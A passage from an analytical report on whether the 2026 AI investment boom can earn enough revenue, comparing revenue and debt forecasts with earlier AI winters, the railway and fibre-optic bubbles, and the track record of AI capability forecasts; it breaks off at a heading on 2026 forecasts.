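| Zandi | $660 billion in 2030 | Revenue *expected* from AI in the United States | About 1.35-fold |
| Zandi | Nearly $780 billion in 2030 | Revenue *needed* to cover costs and investors' returns | |

UBS and Zandi give very different figures for 2030, but they expect almost the same growth. UBS assumes 30 per cent a year, which implies a figure of about $1.1 trillion for 2026. Zandi's figure for 2026 is just over $200 billion, according to *AI放缓将冲击股债？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The two figures are already more than fivefold apart in a year that is nearly over, so almost none of the gap in 2030 comes from different expectations of growth.

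One reason is that Zandi counts only the United States. Another is that UBS probably counts sales along the whole supply chain. If a business pays a developer $100 for AI services, the developer may pay a cloud company $60, and the cloud company may spend $40 of that on chips. The developer, cloud company and chipmaker would together report $200 of AI revenue, but only the customer's $100 can repay their investment. This makes UBS's total a poor guide to whether investors will get their money back.

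Apollo and Zandi differ more substantially on how much revenue the industry needs. Apollo's growth rates imply that end users worldwide now spend about $290 billion a year on AI. If that spending grew at Zandi's rate of 35 per cent a year, it would reach about $530 billion by the end of 2028, roughly a third of Apollo's minimum estimate of what the industry needs. Zandi finds a much smaller shortfall because he requires revenue to cover only costs and a normal return on capital, whereas Apollo adds a healthy margin for every company in the chain.

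In March 2026 Apollo (2026) said the industry would need $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion a year by 2030. By November Apollo had moved that deadline up to 2028, presumably because companies were building faster than it had assumed.

All of these forecasters have a commercial interest in what they predict. Apollo took part in a $35 billion deal to finance chips that Anthropic will use. *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* (Campbell) describes it as a big new player in the market. In July, Apollo (2026) argued that only investment-grade debt, which it arranges as a business, could supply enough money for the build-out. A lender benefits from an estimate that makes the task look huge but achievable. UBS sells investments to wealthy clients, who are more likely to buy shares if they expect a boom. Moody's Analytics sells forecasts and risk assessments, and warnings help it sell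 them. Zandi's figures are still the most useful of the three for this question, because he defines revenue the same way when he compares what is expected with what is required.

### Debt

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but they are now running short of cash. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion between the same two years.

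The industry is borrowing to fill the gap, and Zandi expects borrowing for AI infrastructure to rise from nearly $300 billion to more than $1 trillion by 2030. Over the same period, he expects the ratio of the industry's earnings to its interest payments to fall from about seven to 2.5. Earnings could then drop by only 60 per cent, rather than 85 per cent, before the industry struggled to pay interest, and the weakest borrowers would fail much sooner.

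Debt also concentrates losses on shareholders, because lenders are repaid first. Zandi estimates that the expected shortfall equals about 12 per cent of the capital invested in AI but 18 per cent of shareholders' capital, which implies that shareholders supplied about $67 of every $100 and lenders $33. If the assets are worth only $88, lenders still get their $33 back and shareholders are left with $55, a loss of 18 per cent. If half the money were borrowed, the same $12 loss would be 24 per cent of shareholders' capital.

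The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that large technology companies keep off their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). At the end of September, Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet started, which together are about twice its yearly revenue. Such contracts secure scarce chips and power, but if demand is lower than expected, Google may have to pay for capacity it can't rent out.

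Google and its peers also have large businesses outside AI, and lenders expect the profits from those to cover debt payments in a bad year. But even their credit depends on optimistic forecasts. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* points out that analysts expect the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Bittencourt is more worried about single-site projects whose repayment depends on one tenant doing well in the AI race.

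### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres. If a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the company's chips, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales. Its shares may rise, although no business or household has yet paid for the developer's services. The deal was an ordinary investment if users later pay for those services, but if they don't, the chip company loses its investment and a customer.

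The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Slok's figures suggest how much the industry relies on investors' money. The most profitable companies in the AI supply chain had an average margin of 41 per cent, while OpenAI and Anthropic averaged minus 59 per cent. Usually the company closest to the customer earns the most, but here its suppliers do. Slok concludes that investors in AI developers are paying for the suppliers' profits. That was true of the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's small third-quarter loss shows that a developer can come close to covering its costs within a few quarters.

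Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting customers. This would make its sales a better measure of demand, but it could also remove money that some of its customers need to keep buying.

### What fund managers expected in November 2026

*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey for November expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38 per cent chose the hyperscalers' bonds and 30 per cent chose private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

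*美银基金经理调查* (2026), from the Chinese site 东方财富网, reports that a record 38 per cent also said companies were investing too much. The share naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event) rose from 23 per cent in October to 34 per cent, according to *Bank of America* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ.

The managers were not preparing for a disaster. They held just 3.6 per cent of their assets in cash, and only 3 per cent of them predicted a recession. The share who held more technology stocks than usual still exceeded the share who held fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 points in October.

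The bank published the survey in a week when the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 10 per cent. The index partly recovered soon afterwards and by 27 November was down 5.1 per cent for the month. Croucher notes that some of the fall had little to do with AI's prospects, because interest rates were rising and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal, though he returned within days.

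Neither the survey nor the sell-off is good evidence about how much revenue AI will earn in 2030, but both can affect how much companies build. When share prices fall and lenders ask for higher interest, a project has to earn more to be worth starting. One investment manager told Reuters that slower spending would help the boom last longer, since the hyperscalers would keep more of their cash.

### Who keeps the gains

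Even if AI makes the economy much richer, the companies selling it may collect only a small part of the gain. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 allow a rough estimate of the share these companies need. The table compares the yearly gains the scenarios imply, at today's American GDP of about $33 trillion, with the $780 billion that Zandi says the industry must earn.

| Scenario for 2030 | Yearly gain in American GDP | Share the sellers need to collect |
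|---|---|---|
| Modest change | $0.5 trillion | More than all of it |
| Substantial change | $2.7 trillion | About 29% |
| Extreme change | $10.7 trillion | About 7% |

The comparison is crude because American companies also sell AI abroad, GDP leaves out some of what people gain from AI, and developers would build less if adoption were slow. But it shows that the present build-out makes sense only if AI changes the economy far more than the modest scenario assumes. Even in the substantial scenario, sellers would need to keep more than a quarter of the benefit, which would be hard in a competitive market.

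How much of AI's value developers can keep depends on competition. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a developer that keeps selling the same capability must sell about 13 times as much of it each year to keep its revenue steady. Developers avoid this by releasing better models, but customers may not always want the best. Bittencourt expects businesses to hold down their bills by using cheaper or open models for easy tasks and by limiting how much AI each employee may use. The ECB also lists competition from cheaper models among the risks to AI companies' share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

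Falling prices hurt whoever paid for the equipment, but the equipment keeps working. In the 33 per cent row of the rent table, the owner has earned $25 billion after three years and can never recover the remaining $13 billion. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer might take over the data centre for $4 billion. Rent over the next three years would exceed running costs by about $5.6 billion, so the buyer would make a profit. Users get cheap computing throughout, and only the first owner and its lenders lose money. Something similar happened to the builders of fibre-optic networks around 2000.

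Shareholders can also lose money by paying too much for their shares, even if the company repays its loans and fills its data centres. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. An 8 per cent yearly return on that price would eventually require profits of about $140 billion a year, twice the company's current revenue.

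### The case that the spending is justified

The best argument for the spending is that customers want more computing than anyone can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. The company lowered its capital spending guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) reports that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, was effectively sold out by June. In a typical glut, prices fall and equipment stands idle, and neither was happening in 2026. A data centre recovers its cost in about three years at current rents, which leaves a wide margin for error.

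Recent growth has also been fast enough. AI revenue has to grow 23 to 27 per cent a quarter for two years to meet Apollo's requirement, and Anthropic's grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, even after its growth had slowed sharply. AI revenue of $2 trillion a year would still be only about 3 per cent of what the world's workers earn. If models keep learning to do longer and harder tasks, businesses could pay that much and still save money, and a company that had built too little would lack the capacity to serve them.

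Yardeni Research, which advises investors, thinks investors have exaggerated the danger of a collapse. It expects expensive finance, export controls and opposition to data centres to slow AI but not stop it. It gives a 70 per cent chance to a "Roaring 2020s" in which new technology raises productivity and growth.

Today's scarcity helps companies whose data centres are already running more than it helps those whose data centres will open in 2029. Current demand also includes developers spending investors' money and businesses still experimenting. Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, quotes an economist who expects firms to become more reluctant to pay because AI has been slow to benefit them. Bittencourt's group follows about 200 software and business-service companies that AI should harm early. Analysts expect AI to reduce profits at only about ten of them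 over the next couple of years. AI's revenue does not have to come from these companies, but an industry on its way to $2 trillion would probably take much of its revenue from them.

Zandi expects the shortfall to peak around 2030 and disappear by the mid-2030s. By 2036 he expects revenue of $1.4 trillion against a requirement of about $1.2 trillion. Investors who buy chips in 2027 cannot wait for that revenue, because their chips will be obsolete by then. It will mostly repay those who buy chips in the early 2030s. Investors in the 2027 chips have to recover their money before about 2033. Zandi expects the industry to earn a return of only about 4 per cent during those years, roughly half of what investors require and less than they could get from American government bonds.

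The greatest danger comes when new supply catches up with demand. Vellante (2026), in *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, expects trouble if this happens before businesses have learned to make money from AI, and names 2029 as the year of highest risk. That date is plausible because chip factories take four or five years to build, and many begun during the shortage will open around then. If AI can do much more of the work businesses pay people for by then, businesses will need the extra capacity. Otherwise rents could fall quickly, and the late builders with the most debt would fail first.

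## Past technology booms and how they ended

If AI funding dries up around 2029, it will not be the first time. Governments and companies have cut it sharply more than once when promised results did not arrive, and researchers call these periods AI winters. Each one followed a real advance. People then promised something far more ambitious, often by a certain date, and funders committed money because of these promises. When the results did not arrive on time, funders withdrew their money from good research as well as bad.

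Investors can also lose their money when the technology works. British railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s worked as engineers had predicted, but too few customers paid to use them in time.

### Machine translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University held a demonstration in New York of a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The program used only 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins (2004) recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the demonstration nevertheless led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the project, thought computers might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three.

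The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for about a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to judge the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no computer could translate general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations and understood 29 per cent less.

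The translation programs could not use context to work out what a word meant. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", so one program, translating a list of seeds used in space experiments, printed "onion/bow", and the reader had to choose. Human editors could fix the output, but when Georgetown tried this, it took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. Translators were also plentiful, so even a much better program would have had little value to the agencies paying for it. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government's employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

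ALPAC put the government's spending on machine translation at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996) thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and other research. He says the committee's verdict ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963. By 1967, only a few American institutions still had translation projects, according to Nelson (1967).

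ALPAC also pointed out that the samples from 1954 read better than those from 1964. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because IBM and Georgetown built their system for a few selected sentences, while the later programs had to translate whatever scientists had written. But that difference shows why the 1954 demonstration misled people, since it gave them almost no information about how hard ordinary text would be to translate.

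The committee was right about the programs of its day and about the near future. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes how research revived in the 1980s and produced the first operational systems of that new period. Programs that learned from large collections of translated text later replaced hand-written rules, and a phone can now translate a Russian article in seconds. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, had told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that no one could say how soon.

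### The Lighthill report

British AI research lost much of its support a few years later. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field, and he spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that researchers who had entered the field in 1950 or 1960 with high hopes were disappointed. He judged that large spending on the recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". Robots struggled to tell everyday objects apart.

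He named one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by trying every sequence of actions and has ten choices at each step. It must check a million sequences to plan six steps ahead and a trillion to plan twelve. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look only three steps further in the same time. Programs avoided the explosion only when people had given them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, so success at one task did little to help with the next.

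Lighthill's report set off a loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade in Britain. Funding fell even though Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He most harshly criticized general-purpose robots, which he thought held the field together only loosely.

Computers now routinely recognise speech and handwriting, and they can prove difficult theorems, another area where Lighthill found the results disappointing. As his argument shows, faster machines alone would not have been enough. Researchers also found ways for programs to learn from examples which possibilities were worth trying. Lighthill had considered learning and thought it practical only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. That fairly described the methods he had seen, but later methods could do much more.

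### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s companies began to spend heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment used one called XCON to choose the parts for its customers' computers. Many AI programs were written in Lisp, a programming language that ran slowly on ordinary machines, so Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), two companies founded by MIT researchers, sold computers designed for it.

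By 1986 Lisp machines were a $200 million market, and Symbolics had 58 per cent of it, according to Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Excitement about AI had led many companies to buy machines they did not know how to use. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one had one, and the price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could now run Lisp at about half the cost, and customers would not pay double for a Symbolics machine, even though it was still better.

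LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987, after raising about $40 million. Symbolics lasted until January 1993. It had signed ten-year office leases in 1986 because it expected more growth, and could not find enough tenants to take them over.

Expert systems had a different weakness. People had to write and update every rule, and a program could fail badly on a case that no rule covered. Many of the companies survived by using the software for narrow jobs such as managing computer networks, usually without calling it AI. Phillips takes her title from a complaint in the industry that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked. Today's models handle a far wider range of cases because they learn from examples. Lisp machines had almost no later use, because within a few years ordinary computers could imitate one made by Symbolics at about its original speed.

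Japan's government made a similar bet on a larger scale. In 1982 it began the ten-year Fifth Generation project to build a computer that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. The plan alarmed other countries. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines, and Britain started funding AI again.

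Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Its engineers built machines with up to 512 processors working in parallel. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* calls these machines the fastest of their kind. But the machines could not hold a conversation, and the computer industry had moved in another direction. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

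Philip Treleaven, a British professor, still considered Japan's Fifth Generation project a major success because of its effect on Japanese software research. But he conceded in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that the hopes for speech had been too ambitious. Computers can now talk much as the planners imagined, using chips with thousands of small processors working in parallel. The planners correctly predicted parallel hardware but mistakenly expected it to run programs based on formal logic.

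### Railways in the 1840s

The sums in the AI winters were small beside those in Britain's Railway Mania. Private companies needed Parliament's permission to take land for a line, so its approvals are a good record of their ambitions. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

| Year | Miles of railway that Parliament approved |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
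| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1850 | 8 |

Spending on British railway construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's whole budget. That was about 7 per cent of GDP, a share equal to more than $1 trillion in the United States in 2010. Capital spending by the four big American cloud companies in 2026 comes to about 2 per cent of US GDP.

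Railway share prices fell long before the building stopped. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares in a Yorkshire railway, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 but were down to £20 by the end of 1849. Yet in 1850 investors were still spending more on railways than in any year before 1845, because a line had to be finished to earn even a little.

Odlyzko blames bad forecasts of demand. Investors had reliable figures showing that there would not be enough traffic to pay for so many lines, and they ignored them for years. Railway shares had also crashed after a boom in the 1830s, but the lines begun in that boom became profitable a few years later, so people who had kept their shares did well. This made the sceptics of the 1840s easy to dismiss. Some economic historians disagree and find that share prices followed dividends, growth and risk throughout. If they are right, investors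 judged each piece of news sensibly but still paid for lines that earned much less than expected.

The British public still had the railways after the mania, and Odlyzko notes that one can easily argue the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. In 1855 the Economist called the railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

That split between investors and the public is common, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovating American companies kept 3.7 per cent of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while everyone else, mostly consumers, got the rest. But a mania can benefit the public and still be a poor way to build something. The historian William Quinn told Harford that the rush left Britain with a badly planned network that still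 causes problems. Much of continental Europe planned its lines centrally and avoided these problems.

### Fibre-optic cable in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom repeated for years. In May 2000, Mike O'Dell, a scientist at WorldCom's internet subsidiary UUNET, gave a talk on the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world. UUNET was predicting at least million-fold growth over the next five years.

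Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, had already checked the claim against data from network operators. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. It had grown about as fast as WorldCom said for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the public first came online in large numbers. Growth had then returned to its earlier pace, but investors took the faster rate to be lasting.

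| Years of growth | Traffic if it doubles every year | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 158 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,980 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 312,000 times |

A company that built a fibre network in 1998 for the traffic it expected three years later would not have filled it until about 2009. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many more signals through each fibre, which added to the excess capacity. Prices collapsed, and two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

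Traffic kept growing throughout, and a quantity that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in ten years. Streaming video and cloud computing eventually needed the capacity, but that demand came years too late for the people who had paid for the cables.

### Driverless cars

With driverless cars, the technology itself came later than predicted. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in one within five years. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

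By the early 2010s, cars could handle ordinary traffic on their own, but a car without a driver must also cope with rare events, such as a police officer waving it through a red light. Proving that it can do so takes a great deal of driving. The United States has roughly one road death per 92 million miles driven. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be e^(−*m*/92), which falls to 5 per cent at about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet must drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

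Several companies gave up before then. Uber sold its driverless-car division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo's owner, Google's parent company, could afford to wait. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's date, and kept expanding.

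By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

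### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

Driverless cars look like a good example of the hype cycle, a curve that the technology consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. In this theory, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak that it cannot justify, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", recover more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off when it becomes widely used. If every technology did this, investors could expect AI to crash and then recover.

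The hype cycle theory is hard to test because expectations have no unit of measurement and the stages have no fixed length. A technology that has not crashed may not have reached its peak yet. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the pattern in Gartner's records in *The hype cycle model* (2016) and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could study peaks and disappointments without necessarily keeping the model.

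Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner spotted early and that then moved through the stages roughly as the curve predicts. About 50 appeared for a single year. Gartner may drop a technology for reasons unrelated to its success, so these are not all failures, but they don't support the curve either. Gartner also left out some technologies that became important.

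The Economist estimated more roughly in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures imply that about half of all technologies fall into the trough. A slump in enthusiasm for AI is therefore quite possible, but the hype cycle gives no reason to think that a slump is inevitable or that a recovery would follow. AI has also been through several slumps already, whereas the hype cycle includes only one.

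### Which booms people remember

Historical comparisons can mislead because people do not choose them at random. Suppose 100 technologies rise steeply and 20 of them crash. Famous books cover 15 of the crashes but only eight of the 80 steady successes, because steady success makes a duller story. A reader who judged by those 23 books would think that about two-thirds of steep rises end in a crash, when the true figure is one-fifth.

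The use of mobile phones and solar power grew steeply without a collapse, but investors who paid too much still lost money. The world had about 11 million mobile subscriptions in 1990, 740 million in 2000 and more than five billion in 2010. Subscriptions kept rising through the telecommunications crash, although European phone companies had just paid around €100 billion for licences to offer faster mobile services and had gained little from them. The world's solar power capacity grew about 1,000-fold between 2000 and 2022, while many makers of solar panels went bankrupt.

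Optimists select their examples too, usually citing railways and fibre rather than Lisp machines when they argue that bubbles leave something useful behind. The AI winters are a biased sample of disappointments, because speech recognition and translation eventually worked, and fewer people write the history of technologies that never did. The winters therefore cannot show how often a missed promise comes true later.

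### How today's boom compares

The main difference between today's AI and the AI of the AI winters is that today's has paying customers. American machine translation depended on three government agencies, so one committee's negative report could end most of it. Anthropic's yearly revenue alone is now about a hundred times that of the whole Lisp-machine market in 1986, adjusted for inflation. Existing models would also remain useful even if they stopped improving.

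The AI winters are a better guide to promises about work that AI cannot yet do. The best models do much worse on real office tasks than on tests with clear instructions, just as the translation programs did worse on ordinary text than on the sentences chosen for the 1954 demonstration. If companies are paying for data centres because they expect AI to do most office work soon, a delay of a few years could lead them to withdraw their money even though the models keep improving. For example, driverless cars arrived in one city about three years late, and by then several developers were losing patience.

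The fibre boom is the closest match for AI investment. As with fibre, the technology works, demand is growing quickly, and companies are building to meet forecast demand. AI time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, close to the rate WorldCom claimed for internet traffic, and a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning may explain part of that growth. But the evidence for demand is stronger now than it was for fibre in 1998, when Coffman and Odlyzko's data contradicted the builders' claims. AI computing is scarce in 2026, though that shows only present demand.

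If those companies build too much, they will have less time to wait for demand than the owners of fibre had. Cables and railway lines last for decades, but the chips in an AI data centre may be worth little after six years, well short of the 11-year wait for fibre. Later users would still be able to use the buildings and grid connections, and the methods and models developed during the boom.

An AI crash could also spread further than the railway crash of the 1840s did. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did then. Individual shareholders paid for almost all of Britain's railways and bore most of the losses. AI companies now borrow heavily, so lenders would bear a larger share.

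## How past AI forecasts turned out

Investors in railways and fibre-optic cable lost money because they trusted bad forecasts of demand, and investors in AI rely partly on forecasts of its future capabilities. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

One of the best-known failed forecasts came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1985 the most advanced programs companies could buy were expert systems, each of which did one narrow job.

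Simon had been too early before. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a lecture Simon wrote with Allen Newell. They said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. That took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

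Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Simon's forecast of twenty years falls in the middle of that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

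If researchers always say "about twenty years", predictions made in 1965, 1985 and 2005 point to 1985, 2005 and 2025, and at most one can be right. One suggested explanation is that a date twenty years away makes researchers' work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering of predictions around twenty years away only weak evidence that predictors prefer such dates. They found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

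The paper's other main finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Both authors accept the correction.

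Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Over a third still fell 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share now differed between groups, at 54 per cent for researchers working specifically on human-level AI and 27 per cent for other AI researchers. People who expect human-level AI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it, which may partly explain the gap.

Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect everybody to forecast poorly. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts an event twenty years away gets no quick feedback. It is also much harder to predict when progress will come if it needs a new idea than if it needs only money and work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 for which nobody could sensibly have predicted a solution date.

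### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts for the next few years are easier to check. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

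AI did much better than either group expected. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
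| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives many events a probability of 2.3 per cent should see about one in 43 of them happen. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'. But the results were closely related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four. The table is therefore evidence of one large mistake, but much weaker evidence that these forecasters usually underrate AI.

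The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology cannot explain their error on AI. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

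Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

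### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a very different group, the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, around the end of 2024. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column of the table shows the rise they forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100 per cent means they forecast too small a rise.

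| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
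| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 660–890% |

The group did well on most of the benchmarks. Its biggest benchmark error was on Cybench, where some forecasters thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because these would make their models look dangerous. The group made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI raised its rating of that risk from medium to high, which the group had given a 30 per cent chance of happening.

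The forecasters expected far too little revenue, even though they were among the people most optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure instead of the true one, about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the right starting figure.

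Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made the same mistake. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. She points out that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate AI's usefulness. The scenario "AI 2027" also slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue and overestimated how much AI would help with research, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

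### Forecasts for 2026

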